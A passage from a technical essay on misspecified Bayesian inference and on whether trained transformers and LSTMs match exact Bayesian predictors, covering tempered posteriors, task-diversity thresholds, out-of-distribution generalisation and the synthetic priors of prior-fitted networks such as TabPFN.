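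Now suppose the owner decides each morning whether to pay $20 for insurance against a $100 breakdown. The true expected loss is $10, so the owner should decline. A learner that has converged to the 30% rate calculates an expected loss of $30 and buys the insurance. A learner that has converged to the 0.1% rate, which is worse by KL divergence, would correctly decline. More data only strengthens the first learner's posterior belief in the 30% rate, so it keeps buying.

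When a learner fits a normal distribution to data that aren't normal, the KL-nearest choice has the correct mean and standard deviation. That is enough for someone who needs only the mean, but it can give a badly wrong probability for an extreme event. Owhadi and colleagues illustrate this with readings six standard deviations from the mean. A normal distribution gives these a probability of about two in a billion, while another distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives one in 36, which is about 14 million times higher. They call this comparison "almost perversely extreme", since a moderate sample would reveal such odd data. They worry more about distributions that look normal in the middle but have somewhat fatter tails, which a reasonable sample may not reveal.

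The same feature of log-loss makes the nearest distribution sensitive to outliers. Jewson (2026) points out in the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the loss grows without limit as the probability of an observation approaches zero. Removing one outlier, or slightly changing the tails of the model, can therefore change the inferences greatly.

### Two wrong coins at the same distance

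Sometimes no single allowed task is nearest to the true one. In *A Research Question*, the machine-learning researcher Huszár considers a coin whose true bias is 1/2 when the only allowed biases are 1/3 and 2/3. As before, each head adds one bit in favour of the two-thirds coin and each tail removes one. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the log-odds follow a random walk with no drift towards either allowed bias.

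As flips accumulate, the posterior tends to move away from half and half and toward near-certainty in one of the two wrong coins. This happens because the lead of heads over tails is a random walk, and its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of flips. A lead of seven in either direction is enough to put one coin above 99%. The learner is more than 99% sure of one of the wrong coins 48% of the time after 100 flips, and 94% of the time after 10,000.

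The certainty isn't permanent, because a random walk of this kind always returns to zero. A learner that is sure of one coin will eventually be just as sure of the other, and then change again. Berk warned of this sort of behaviour, noting that the posterior need not converge when the carrier has several points. The reversals can take a very long time. In about half of all sequences of 10,000 flips, the counts of heads and tails are never equal during the last 5,000.

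Predicting with either coin loses about 0.085 bits per flip, and over 10,000 flips the learner loses about 810 bits in total. A forecaster that kept the two coins equally weighted regardless of the data would predict 1/2 every time and lose nothing. Likewise, for the 0.2 and 0.6 coins, a fixed mixture with three-quarters of the weight on the 0.6 coin predicts 1/2. Bayes' rule shifts the weights away from these mixtures because, under the prior, one coin produces every flip in the episode. Holding the weights fixed amounts to assuming that a coin is picked afresh before each flip, which has zero probability under the prior.

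Hutter's bound on total loss applies only relative to the allowed tasks. The argument works for any term in the Bayesian mixture, true or not, so with equal priors the learner's total loss is never more than one bit above that of the better of the two coins, but its excess loss relative to the true task has no bound. Huszár concludes that exact Bayesian inference is not the best a predictor could do here, and asks whether a trained network would do the same, better or much worse, since training does not determine how it behaves in this case.

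### Overconfident trees

Biologists have met this problem when using DNA to infer evolutionary trees. Bayesian methods give each candidate tree a posterior probability. As Yang and Zhu recount in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018), the first such calculation gave a tree of the great apes a probability of 0.9999 from 739 DNA sites. Later analyses often gave conflicting trees probabilities near 1, depending on which species the researchers included or which model of evolution they assumed.

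Yang and Zhu proved that when two models are equally wrong and make different predictions, the posterior in large samples concentrates almost entirely on one of them, with each model favored half the time. They illustrate this with a fair coin and two models that set the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. One model's posterior probability exceeds 99% in 73% of data sets after 1,000 flips, and in 99% of data sets after a million. They also simulated DNA from four species that had split from a common ancestor all at once, with some sites evolving faster than others. The analysis assumed a single rate for all sites and allowed only trees in which each split produces two branches. One of the three possible trees received nearly all the posterior probability, and with enough data, each tree was favored in this way in about a third of data sets.

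Exact ties must be rare outside examples, but near-ties cause much the same trouble. Yang and Zhu changed the allowed biases to 0.42 and 0.6, which made 0.42 slightly less wrong, so the learner would eventually settle on it. After 1,000 flips, the evidence favours 0.42 by about 11 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 17 bits. In 15% of data sets, the learner is more than 99% sure of 0.6, the worse value. This happens in over 1% of data sets at every length from 36 flips to 11,611. The average advantage grows with the number of flips and the noise only with its square root, so the learner does eventually favour 0.42, but the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". The problem occurs only when the wrong answers are on opposite sides of the true bias. With allowed biases of 0.4 and 0.42, the learner settles on 0.42.

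A learner can favor a wrong answer even when the right one is among the candidates, if something else in the model is wrong. In another simulation, the candidates included the true tree, but the analysis again assumed that all sites evolve at the same rate. With 10,000 sites, a wrong tree passed the 99% mark in 17% of data sets.

Another possible explanation for the biologists' overconfidence is that sites in a gene influence one another, so treating them as independent exaggerates the evidence. Yang and Zhu reply that this should cause more trouble in protein-coding genes than in the DNA between them, whereas the evidence suggests the opposite. They grant that it may be legitimate to blame the user for leaving out the true model, but they don't think an inference method should be so sensitive to its assumptions.

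Statisticians have tried resampling to make the conclusions less extreme. They draw many new data sets from the original one, with replacement, and count how often each model wins. Yang and Zhu report that in the fair-coin example, the resulting support for a model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, instead of clustering near the two extremes. A reader's comment on *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, recommends a related method by Huggins and Miller, which averages the posterior over the resampled data sets. For two equally wrong coins and many flips, the two methods give almost the same numbers, and one coin or the other would still receive more than 95% support in a tenth of data sets.

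### Intervals of the wrong width

According to the same blog post, statisticians usually prefer Bayesian inference about continuous parameters to posterior probabilities for a list of separate models. But continuous parameters have their own problem, even when the nearest value is exactly what the user wants.

A Bayesian learner can report a 95% credible interval, a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. If the model is correct and reasonably smooth, and there is plenty of data, such intervals also contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that this coverage can fail when the model is wrong, because the intervals are centred correctly but may be too wide or too narrow.

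In their example, a learner estimates a mean and assumes that each reading has a standard deviation of 1. Its 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the average of n readings. If the real standard deviation is 3, a correct 95% interval would be three times as wide, and the learner's interval contains the true mean only 49% of the time. If the real standard deviation is 10, it contains the mean only 16% of the time. If the readings are less noisy than the learner assumes, the interval is too wide and contains the mean more than 95% of the time.

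Taking more readings doesn't help, because the interval and the actual error shrink at the same rate. But in the earlier example, with a true value of 20 and a prior centred on 0, enough readings made the stated error accurate. Jewson draws the same contrast for models with a fixed number of parameters, where more data reduces the influence of a poor prior but generally can't fix a wrong model. For a meta-trained learner, both kinds of error come from the training distribution. A designer who generates all the training readings with a standard deviation of 1 has in effect given every other noise level zero prior probability.

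### A posterior that passes over the best model

In the cases so far, the posterior has ended up on one of the nearest allowed tasks. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) describes a simple regression problem in which it appears not to do so.

In one version, the true relation between input and output is a flat line at zero. A coin flip decides how each data point arises. On heads, the point has a random input between −1 and 1, and its output is zero plus noise. On tails, the point is (0, 0), with no noise. The learner considers polynomials of degree 0 to 50, and its only false assumption is that the noise is equally large everywhere. The flat line has substantial prior probability, and of the models considered, it is the closest to the truth in KL divergence and gives the smallest squared error.

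With 100 data points, the posterior's average prediction is a wiggly curve that fits the noise. If the researchers delete the points at (0, 0), the same learner does very well, even though the deleted points lie exactly on the correct line.

In a longer version posted in 2014, Grünwald and van Ommen replace the polynomials with up to 50 or 100 unrelated inputs, of which only the first four matter. When the noise assumption was correct, the learner selected only those four. When half the points were noiseless, the posterior moved to models with too many inputs and the learner overestimated its accuracy. It needed very large samples to recover, and larger ones with 100 inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer, but have not proved, that it would never recover with an unlimited number of inputs. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved a similar failure in a more artificial classification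 problem.

This doesn't contradict the 2006 theorem, which requires much stronger conditions than those that suffice when the model is correct. Grünwald and van Ommen show that their example violates even the weaker conditions of a later theorem.

The explanation is again that a mixture predicts better than any of its parts. The complicated curves pass close to zero at the input where half the data lie and disagree elsewhere, so their averaged forecast is narrow at that input and wide elsewhere. The real noise has this pattern, which no single allowed model can reproduce. The mixture therefore has a lower log-loss than the flat line, and the posterior keeps its probability on the curves in the mixture. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. Keeping the mixture raises the regression learner's squared error, whereas the learner with two wrong coins did badly because it gave up a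 good mixture. Grünwald and van Ommen write that standard Bayesian inference is fine if log-loss is all that matters.

They admit they chose the example "evilly". The problem was smaller but did not go away in variations where the easy points had a little noise or lay elsewhere.

### Making the evidence count for less

Their repair is a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power η, usually between 0 and 1:

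tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the learner never moves from its prior. For values between 0 and 1, each observation contributes only a fraction η of its usual evidence in bits. Several researchers had proposed the idea independently before Grünwald suggested it as a remedy for misspecification. In the polynomial example, a power of about 0.4 removed most of the overfitting.

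The right power η depends on the unknown truth, so the learner has to estimate it. Choosing the η with the best running log-loss, as a Bayesian naturally would, doesn't fix the problem. It tends to pick a value near 1, because the misleading mixture has an excellent log-loss. For each candidate η, Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm goes through the data in order and forms the tempered posterior before each new point. It then scores the expected loss of a single model drawn at random from that posterior, rather than the loss of the average forecast, because averaging hides disagreement among the models. The algorithm keeps the η with the lowest total. In the regression experiments with the wrong noise assumption, SafeBayes did far better than standard inference. It needed about twice as many points as in the correct-model experiments, as one would expect when half the points carry little information.

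Tempering makes inference worse when the model is right. SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard inference in those experiments, and a fixed power of 1/2 would double the number of flips needed to recognise the one-in-a-million coin, from about 60 to about 120.

Tempering also doesn't fix every kind of misspecification. With the two equally wrong coins, a power of 1/2 lowers the learner's chance of being over 99% sure of one coin from 48% to 19% after 100 flips, but only from 94% to 90% after 10,000. This is because the log-odds still follow a random walk, with smaller steps. SafeBayes couldn't find a better power either, except by luck, since a coin drawn at random has the same expected loss whatever the weights.

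Tempering can widen an interval that is too narrow. In the example with a real standard deviation of 3, a power of 1/9 gives exactly the right width. But if the learner also estimated a second quantity whose noise it had judged correctly, the same power would make the second interval three times too wide. Jewson notes that a single power cannot in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter, and describes newer methods that adjust the shape of the likelihood instead.

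Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested SafeBayes against three other ways of choosing the power. All four worked well in some examples, but in others the misspecification was too severe for any of them. Syring and Martin's method produced accurate intervals most dependably. It resamples the data and adjusts the power until the intervals contain the target as often as they should. The other methods had different aims, so their weaker results on this measure are unsurprising.

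A more radical approach replaces log-loss with another loss, such as one that limits the influence of outliers or one that measures how badly a decision turns out. Jewson's review justifies this by defining the posterior as the distribution over tasks that minimises the sum of its average log-loss on the data and its KL divergence from the prior. This definition doesn't require any task to be true, and it still makes sense with a different loss.

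The machine owner could score each allowed breakdown rate by the money it would lead them to spend. Over 100 days with ten breakdowns, acting on the 0.1% rate costs $1,000 and acting on the 30% rate costs $2,000, so the posterior now favours the 0.1% rate, which leads to the better decision. The odds are the exponential of the difference in loss, so they depend on the unit, and are about 2.7 to one if the owner counts in thousands of dollars and e¹⁰⁰⁰ to one in single dollars. Likelihoods have a fixed scale because probabilities add up to one, but the user has to calibrate the scale of other losses, typically with the same methods that set the power in tempering.

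Jewson describes the field as new and fast-moving. It has no agreed default, so users still have to decide what they want the learner to get right.

### When no allowed task survives

All these results assume that at least one allowed task could have produced the data. Suppose training used only two-headed and two-tailed coins, and the learner is then given a fair coin. If the first flip is heads, the learner becomes certain that the coin is two-headed. If the next flip is tails, both tasks have zero likelihood, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and the posterior is undefined.

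The theorems don't cover this case. Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2006 theorem assumes that some allowed distribution has a finite KL divergence from the truth, which guarantees that this distribution gives the observed data positive probability. When the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero, they define the ratio as zero, which leaves the learner with no beliefs. Owhadi and colleagues also consider only observations with positive probability. Tempering doesn't help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

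A zero likelihood can harm a learner's predictions even when it leaves some task possible. Suppose a coin lands heads 1% of the time, and a learner allows only two possibilities: the coin never lands heads, or it lands heads 99% of the time. During a long initial run of tails, the learner becomes almost sure that the coin never lands heads, and its forecasts are nearly perfect. The first head rules out that possibility permanently, so the learner becomes certain of the other one and stays certain however many tails follow. It then predicts heads with 99% confidence and loses about 6.5 bits per flip.

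Networks rarely give any outcome a probability of exactly zero, because the standard output layer assigns every outcome a positive probability. A network trained on two-headed and two-tailed coins would therefore still produce a forecast after a head and a tail, but Bayes' rule does not constrain that forecast.

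## Do trained networks behave as the Bayesian account predicts?

Trained networks usually match the exact Bayesian predictor on tasks like those in training. On other tasks, some networks make the same errors as exact inference with the training prior, and some fail where exact inference would succeed. Others do better than exact inference could, because they have learned a more general rule than the training tasks required.

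### What a perfect training score leaves open

The training loss weights each context by how often it occurs in training, so predictions in contexts that never occur don't affect the loss. Tong and colleagues note that the loss "places no restriction" on these predictions, so a network with a perfect training score could still predict anything in those contexts.

An off-support task can still produce contexts that were possible in training. Suppose training used coins that land heads one-third or two-thirds of the time, and the learner then faces a fair coin. Either training coin could produce any sequence of flips, so training in principle determines the forecast after every sequence, but in practice it does so only for short ones. About one in 4,500 training sequences of 100 flips has exactly 50 heads. For 1,000 flips and exactly 500 heads, the proportion is about one in 10²⁷, so no training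 run would include such a sequence. Training therefore does not settle the question that Huszár raised about this coin in *A Research Question*.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, make the same point about all models that predict one token at a time. Two such models can have almost the same loss and still behave very differently on unusual prompts. So good performance on new data from the training distribution can't explain everything that makes language models useful.

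The data alone can't determine what a network predicts in unfamiliar contexts, and Tong and colleagues attribute those predictions to the architecture. A transformer computes a smooth function of its inputs, so its behaviour on familiar inputs extends in some definite way to unfamiliar ones. But smooth functions that fit the training data equally well can still differ elsewhere. To show this, Tong and colleagues construct a polynomial that equals zero at every training input and one at a chosen new input. Adding a large multiple of it to one of a network's outputs would leave all the training predictions unchanged and could change the new prediction drastically. They don't claim that a real transformer can represent this polynomial exactly.

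They also measured how far the forecasts of small transformers depart from a Bayesian reference as the context becomes less familiar. The transformers had learned addition, subtraction and multiplication in modular arithmetic from examples accompanied by an instruction. They then moved the instruction's internal representation away from those used in training. Bayes' rule does not determine a forecast for an instruction that never occurred, so the reference combined the exact posterior with a fixed rule for scoring new instructions. With 64 examples in the context, the largest difference between the transformer's forecast and the reference forecast averaged 0.10 when the new instruction was close to a familiar one, at a quarter of the typical distance between training instructions. It averaged 0.46 at the full distance and 0.56 at four times the distance. The number of examples mattered much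 less than the distance. The hidden task was always one of the three from training, so the experiment tested unfamiliar contexts, not off-support tasks.

When a test changes only how often tasks occur, and the contexts stay familiar, the Bayesian account predicts that a network will keep applying its training prior. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) describes transformers trained on regression problems, half of which came with a description of the hidden coefficients. For one group of networks, the description was relevant 90% of the time during training. Given a description and no examples, an exact predictor with that prior would multiply the description's forecast by 0.9. The networks multiplied it by about 0.88, even in a test where every description was relevant. In that test, a description was worth only 60% as many examples to them as it would have been to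 a predictor that knew every description was relevant. The networks' prior was wrong for the test, but they applied it almost exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes, since a single description gives no sign that descriptions have become more reliable.

### Large values and missing frequencies

A network can also depart from the Bayesian predictor on tasks inside the support. Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, trained LSTMs on regression problems in which a hidden matrix turned each input into an output. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches inputs in different directions. Each training episode used a new matrix with standard normal entries and 20 examples with noise of standard deviation 0.01.

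Within the range usual in training, the LSTMs learned much as a Bayesian would, learning large and small singular values at about the same rate. A singular value 50 times smaller took them only 1.05 times as long to learn, compared with about nine times as long for an ordinary network that learned a single problem by gradient descent. But when a test matrix had singular values larger than 95% of those in training, the LSTMs progressively failed to learn their full size.

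The prior does not explain this failure. A normal prior gives positive density to every matrix, so large singular values are rare but never excluded. Bayes' rule weights each source by its precision, and the noise here is so small that the whole prior counts for only one ten-thousandth of an example. After ten examples, the exact Bayesian estimate would fall short by about one part in 100,000, whether the singular value was large or small. In the earlier example with a true value of 20, the prior pulled the estimate down to 18.2 because the noise was as large as the prior's spread.

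Rabinowitz suggests that the LSTM's internal units saturate, meaning they stop responding when the outputs grow too large. LSTMs trained on larger matrices failed at correspondingly larger values, so the architecture doesn't determine where this happens. The networks seem to have learned a working range that suited most of their training episodes. As a result, they behave as if their prior had much thinner tails than the one that generated the data.

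Small singular values gave the opposite result. Rabinowitz trained other LSTMs on matrices whose singular values all lay within a fixed range, and these networks learned values below that range as quickly and as well as values inside it. An exact Bayesian predictor would estimate those smaller values to be at the bottom of the range, because with so little noise its posterior would settle on the nearest matrix that the prior allows.

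In another experiment, the task was a curve made by adding sine waves of different frequencies. LSTMs trained only on curves with frequencies 3, 4 and 5 did not fit other frequencies at all. The exact predictor would also fail, because its prior gives zero probability to curves containing any other frequency. Its forecast is an average of curves that the prior allows, and averaging sums of those three frequencies cannot introduce a new one.

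The match doesn't prove that the LSTMs were doing Bayesian inference on the unfamiliar curves, because a network that had never learned to represent the other frequencies would behave the same way. The experiment with small singular values shows that a network need not be limited to the tasks it was trained on, and later work looked for the conditions under which networks generalize beyond those tasks.

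### From a list of tasks to a general rule

One such condition is the number of training tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, drew a fixed set of regression vectors from a normal distribution and trained transformers only on that set. Two Bayesian predictors serve as comparisons for these transformers. The memorising predictor uses the fixed set as its prior, while the generalising predictor uses the whole normal distribution, which makes it equivalent to ridge regression, a standard method that fits the data while keeping the coefficients small.

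The memorising predictor is the best one for the training stream. It needs only enough evidence to pick one vector from a list, which is about 11.5 bits for a list of 3,000. The generalising predictor has to estimate every coefficient afresh, so it does worse in training but can learn vectors that were never on the list.

With up to about 64 training vectors, the transformers closely followed the memorising predictor and could not learn new vectors, but with many more they departed from it and could learn new ones. For the smaller transformers that Raventós and colleagues studied, this change happened at about 2^11.5 (nearly 3,000) vectors. Beyond this task-diversity threshold, the learning curves resembled those of a network trained on unlimited vectors. Training for 2 million steps instead of 500,000 barely changed the curves.

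The behaviour the paper calls non-Bayesian is non-Bayesian only relative to the training set. Ridge regression is exact Bayesian inference with a normal prior, and these transformers behaved like a Bayesian with a broader prior than the one they were trained on, which is suboptimal under the training loss. *Surprising Deviations from Bayesian View in In-Context Learning* (Panwar and colleagues, 2023) likewise starts from the observation that a model with unlimited data and compute would learn the training distribution and predict as a Bayesian. Any departure from Bayesian prediction therefore reflects the limits of a real network or of its training, even when it helps on new tasks.

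Aswadi and colleagues found the same threshold by recovering the posterior from generated sequences instead of comparing predictions. As the number of training tasks grew, the recovered posterior shifted from the memorising posterior towards the generalising one. This happened for regression, coloured balls drawn from urns, and Markov chains.

Their results with few training tasks are some of the most direct evidence of misspecified Bayesian inference in a trained network. They trained a transformer on eight urns, each with its own proportions of twelve colours, and then gave it 16 balls from an urn outside the set. The recovered posterior matched the one Bayes' rule gives when only the eight training urns are possible. A transformer trained on four Markov chains gave a similar but rougher match. The regression network, as the first section described, matched neither reference on unfamiliar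 contexts, so training on few tasks doesn't always produce this pattern.

### Why a network learns the worse solution first

It is odd that a network would ever learn the other predictor if the memorising one has the lower training loss. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They trained transformers on urn, linear regression and classification tasks. In the classification task, a network could label an item either by recalling it from training or by copying the label of a similar item in the context.

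In all three settings, the predictor a transformer resembled depended on the number of training tasks and the length of training. The transformer memorised when there were few tasks and generalised when there were many. With an intermediate number, it started close to the generalising predictor and later moved to the memorising one, a pattern called transient generalisation. Aswadi and colleagues also observed this, with 32 training tasks for urns and regression and eight for Markov chains.

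Wurgaft and colleagues model training itself as a kind of Bayesian inference, in which the hypotheses are the two predictors and the evidence is the training data. In outline,

log-odds of memorising ≈ effective training × loss saved by memorising − extra complexity of memorising.

Early in training, the second term dominates, so the network learns the simpler solution. Memorising is more complex because the network has to store every task separately. As training continues, the reduction in loss from memorising adds up and can eventually outweigh the added complexity.

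More training tasks delay the switch because a longer list takes more storage and brings less benefit per example. The benefit falls because a longer list of vectors drawn from a normal distribution more closely resembles the distribution itself. If the storage doubles while the benefit per example falls, the time to the switch must more than double. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted this growth from their model and confirmed it. With only three adjustable numbers, the model predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including in conditions they had not used to set those numbers.

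Between the two extremes, the model treats a network's forecast as a weighted average of the two predictors' forecasts. Training sets the weights, and the context doesn't change them. A fully Bayesian learner that was unsure which of the two priors was right would instead compare them on each new context and turn to the broader one when no training task fitted. A network that follows Wurgaft and colleagues' description would keep giving the memorised tasks the same share of its forecast, however badly they fitted.

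In the middle range, longer training lowers the training loss and brings the network closer to exact inference with its training prior, which removes its ability to learn new tasks. Because the loss keeps falling, it can't be used to detect this problem.

### From part of a sphere to the whole

In the experiments on task diversity, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks and fell between familiar ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* whether a transformer can also learn tasks from a region that training left out.

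Each task was again a regression vector, this time with ten coefficients and length 1, so the possible tasks form the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere. Goddard and colleagues drew the training tasks from a cap of this sphere, which contains all the vectors within a certain angle of a fixed central direction. They trained twelve transformers on caps with angles from 15 to 180 degrees (the whole sphere) and tested each one on vectors at every angle. Each context had 50 examples.

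For caps smaller than about 120 degrees, the transformers did well on new vectors from inside the cap and worse outside it. From about 120 degrees upward, they did about equally well everywhere, even on vectors pointing almost directly away from the cap's centre. With added noise of variance 0.25, the change came at about 135 degrees.

An exact Bayesian predictor with a cap as its prior could not do this. It forecasts with the posterior mean, the average of the allowed vectors weighted by their posterior probabilities. The average of several points on a sphere lies inside the sphere, so the posterior mean can be anywhere in the cap's convex hull, the solid region obtained by filling in the cap. Goddard and colleagues argue, not quite correctly, that the mean must lie in the cap itself, so that the predictor can at best choose the allowed vector closest to the true one.

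The correction weakens the argument for large caps but not for caps near the transition. If the true vector is 175 degrees from the centre of a 120-degree cap, the nearest vector in the cap is 55 degrees away, and predicting with it gives an average squared error of 0.85. The nearest point in the cap's convex hull gives 0.25. That is still above 0.04, the highest loss that counted as good when the team later classified networks by how well they generalised, so even the best possible posterior mean would have failed. For a 150-degree cap, the nearest point in the hull gives an error of only 0.017, which would have passed.

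To reach that point, however, the posterior would have to stay spread around the cap's rim, and many precise examples would concentrate it near the closest allowed vector. In the experiments without noise, ten examples are enough to determine the true vector exactly, so if that vector lies outside the cap, every allowed vector has zero likelihood and the posterior is undefined. The transformers' success on the far side of the sphere therefore can't come from Bayesian inference with the training prior.

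How impressive this result is depends on how much of the sphere training left out. In ten dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given one, so a 120-degree cap contains about 94% of the sphere and a 135-degree cap contains more than 99%. But in three dimensions a 120-degree cap contains only 75%, and the transition stayed near 120 degrees when Goddard and colleagues changed the number of dimensions, so the angle seems to matter more than the share of tasks that training includes.

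Transformers trained on caps of about 45 degrees or more also performed perfectly on vectors shorter than 1 within the same angle, although every training vector had length 1. A predictor certain that the length was 1 would, given enough precise examples, choose a vector of length 1 in roughly the right direction. For a true vector of length 0.5, its squared error would be 0.25.

Goddard and colleagues compared the transformers with ordinary least squares, which fits the examples without favouring any vector. Transformers trained on large caps performed much like least squares, although their error didn't quite reach zero after ten noiseless examples, whereas the error of least squares did. Transformers trained on small caps beat least squares on tasks from within their own cap when the context was short, which is the benefit of a strong prior. The transformer trained on the smallest cap,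 15 degrees, did worse than least squares in long contexts, even on tasks from inside that cap. Exact Bayesian inference would have recovered those vectors without error, so this network was not fully Bayesian even on familiar tasks.

Least squares is close to Bayesian inference with a very broad prior, but Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior would reproduce their transformers' behaviour. Without an answer, calling the networks Bayesian with a broader prior only describes their behaviour after the fact and doesn't predict how far a given network will generalise beyond the training tasks.

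### Undecided networks and combined rules

The examples with two wrong coins showed that exact inference can become almost certain of one wrong answer when a mixture would predict better. In *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) tested small transformers on data that no single training task explained. They found that the transformers were less prone than exact inference to settle on one task, and compared this with a tempered posterior.

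Reacting more weakly to evidence than exact inference does could help when the prior excludes the truth. Suppose a fair coin lands heads 55 times in 100 flips, but the prior allows only heads probabilities of one-third and two-thirds. Exact inference gives odds of 1,024 to one in favour of two-thirds and forecasts heads with probability 0.666. A learner that reached odds of only four to one would forecast 0.6, which is closer to the true value of 0.5.

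This could happen without the transformers detecting the misspecification. Tong and colleagues' transformers also responded more weakly to evidence than the exact predictor when the true task was among the candidates, and there the weak response only made their predictions worse. A network that commits slowly to one candidate will predict better when every candidate is wrong but worse when one is right. To show that a network adapts to misspecification, researchers would have to find that it commits more slowly when no candidate fits than when one does.

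Ujváry and colleagues' second finding is harder to explain as slow inference. Suppose half the training sequences show red shapes that grow, the other half show blue shapes that shrink, and a prompt then shows red shapes that shrink. Neither kind of sequence could have produced the prompt, so its likelihood is zero under both and the posterior is undefined. A person would probably combine the colour from one rule with the change of size from the other and expect a smaller red shape next. Ujváry and colleagues report that transformers can also combine rules in this way. A tempered posterior would be undefined too, so they conclude that no form of Bayesian inference based only on the training data can account for this behaviour. A companion abstract, *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, hypothesises that transformers learn general algorithms instead of only fitting the mixture of training tasks.

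The finding rules out a prior based only on the training data, but not a broader one. A Bayesian whose prior had separate parts for colour and size would give the combined sequence some probability from the start and could continue it. The network's architecture and training process could favour separable rules in a way that acts like such a prior.

Transformers don't combine rules reliably. Sacramento and colleagues (2024) built tasks from a small number of modules, trained transformers on some combinations and tested them on the rest. The transformers struggled, although the architecture could in principle do the task. They succeeded only after the researchers added a bottleneck that forced the network to infer the task first and then carry it out in a separate step. A possible reason for the initial failure is that an unrestricted transformer can predict the training combinations well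 without representing the modules separately, and the training loss doesn't penalise this.

Tong and colleagues describe a way to carry out an off-support task without inferring it. If a plan breaks the task into familiar steps, the learner needs only to recognise each step, so it doesn't matter that the whole task still has zero probability. The errors of the steps add up, so ten steps with an error of 2% each could produce a total error of up to 20%.

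Researchers tested this with Llama3.2-3B, a small language model, after training it further on six-digit addition. The target task was seven-digit addition. One plan used only operations the model had practised, such as six-digit addition, single-digit addition and multiplication by ten. The other included seven-digit additions as intermediate steps. The model made steadier progress with the first plan, while the second gave worse results than asking for the answer directly. The researchers supplied both plans, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can find a suitable plan itself.

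### What makes a network more or less Bayesian?

How far a network generalizes depends on both the number of training tasks and their spread. Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 transformers, varying the size of the cap and the number of vectors drawn from it, from 4 to 2,048. With too few vectors, a transformer learned only those vectors and failed on others from the same cap. With many vectors from a small cap, it learned new ones inside the cap but not outside. It learned the whole sphere only with many vectors from a large cap. A designer who adds more tasks of the same kind may get a network that handles every variation on the familiar tasks but still fails on tasks that differ more from them.

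Transformers with two, three and ten layers all began to generalise at about 120 degrees, so depth did not affect this transition. The angle depended on the form of the task. It was about 135 degrees when the outputs were yes-or-no labels, and about 60 or 135 degrees when a small nonlinear network defined the task, depending on how the team sampled that network's parameters. No theory yet predicts these angles, so 120 degrees can't be carried over to other kinds of task.

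Architecture can also matter when contexts are longer than any in training, a case that *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* considers. The paper constructs a transformer that approximates the Bayesian forecast by gradient descent, with each attention layer improving the approximation. Whether the network still works on longer contexts depends on how it normalises its internal quantities and on how many attention layers it has. The network can therefore depart from Bayes' rule because the context length is unfamiliar, even when the task and the prior are entirely correct.

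The kind of change between training and test may matter most. Goddard and colleagues changed only the hidden vector, keeping the same input distribution and a linear relation between inputs and outputs. They cite three studies in which transformers did poorly under other changes. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz changed the input distribution, and Yadlowsky and colleagues changed the kind of function that relates inputs to outputs. Hill and colleagues kept the functions linear but tested vectors at right angles to all those in training.

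The last of these failures is consistent with Goddard and colleagues' success with vectors pointing almost the opposite way, because the training tasks differ in which parts of the input a network needs. Even a small cap contains vectors that differ from one another in all ten dimensions, so a network trained on it needs every part of the input. If all the training vectors are instead at right angles to some direction, the part of the input along that direction never affects the output, and a network can ignore it without doing worse in training. When a test task then depends on that part, no number of examples will help unless the network has some way to use it.

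## What happens when designers write the prior themselves?

The small networks in the previous sections learned priors that researchers chose for an experiment. Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) apply the same method to practical prediction. Their designers write a program that generates synthetic datasets, train a transformer on millions of them, and release the network for use on real data. Most PFNs work on tables in which each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan, and one column holds the label to predict.

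Training works as it did for coins, with tables in place of flips. In each episode, the program generates a table from a hidden rule and hides some of the labels, and the network predicts them using the labelled rows as context. The program therefore serves as the task prior. After the designers train the network once, a user can supply a real table with some labels missing, and the network predicts them in a single forward pass.

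The program can be very short. *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (Müller, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives one for linear regression that draws a vector of coefficients from a normal distribution, draws each row's features from another, and computes the label from the coefficients and features with a little noise. The program can also be far more complicated than older Bayesian methods allow, because those methods usually have to calculate how probable the data are under each candidate rule, whereas training a PFN only requires samples.

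### What the programs contain

The best-known PFN is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. Its prior consists mainly of structural causal models, which are sets of variables linked by arrows that show what affects what. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes how the program builds a table. The program chooses the numbers of rows and columns, draws a random graph without loops, and gives each variable a formula that combines the variables pointing to it. It fills the variables with no incoming arrows with random values, then follows the arrows to compute the rest, adding noise. It picks some variables as features and one as the label, and hides the others. In some tables the label causes the features, and in others a hidden variable affects both.

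The original TabPFN of 2023 drew half its tables from causal models and half from Bayesian neural networks. For the second half, the program gave a small neural network random weights and used it to compute labels from random inputs. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), versions from TabPFNv2 onwards use only causal models.

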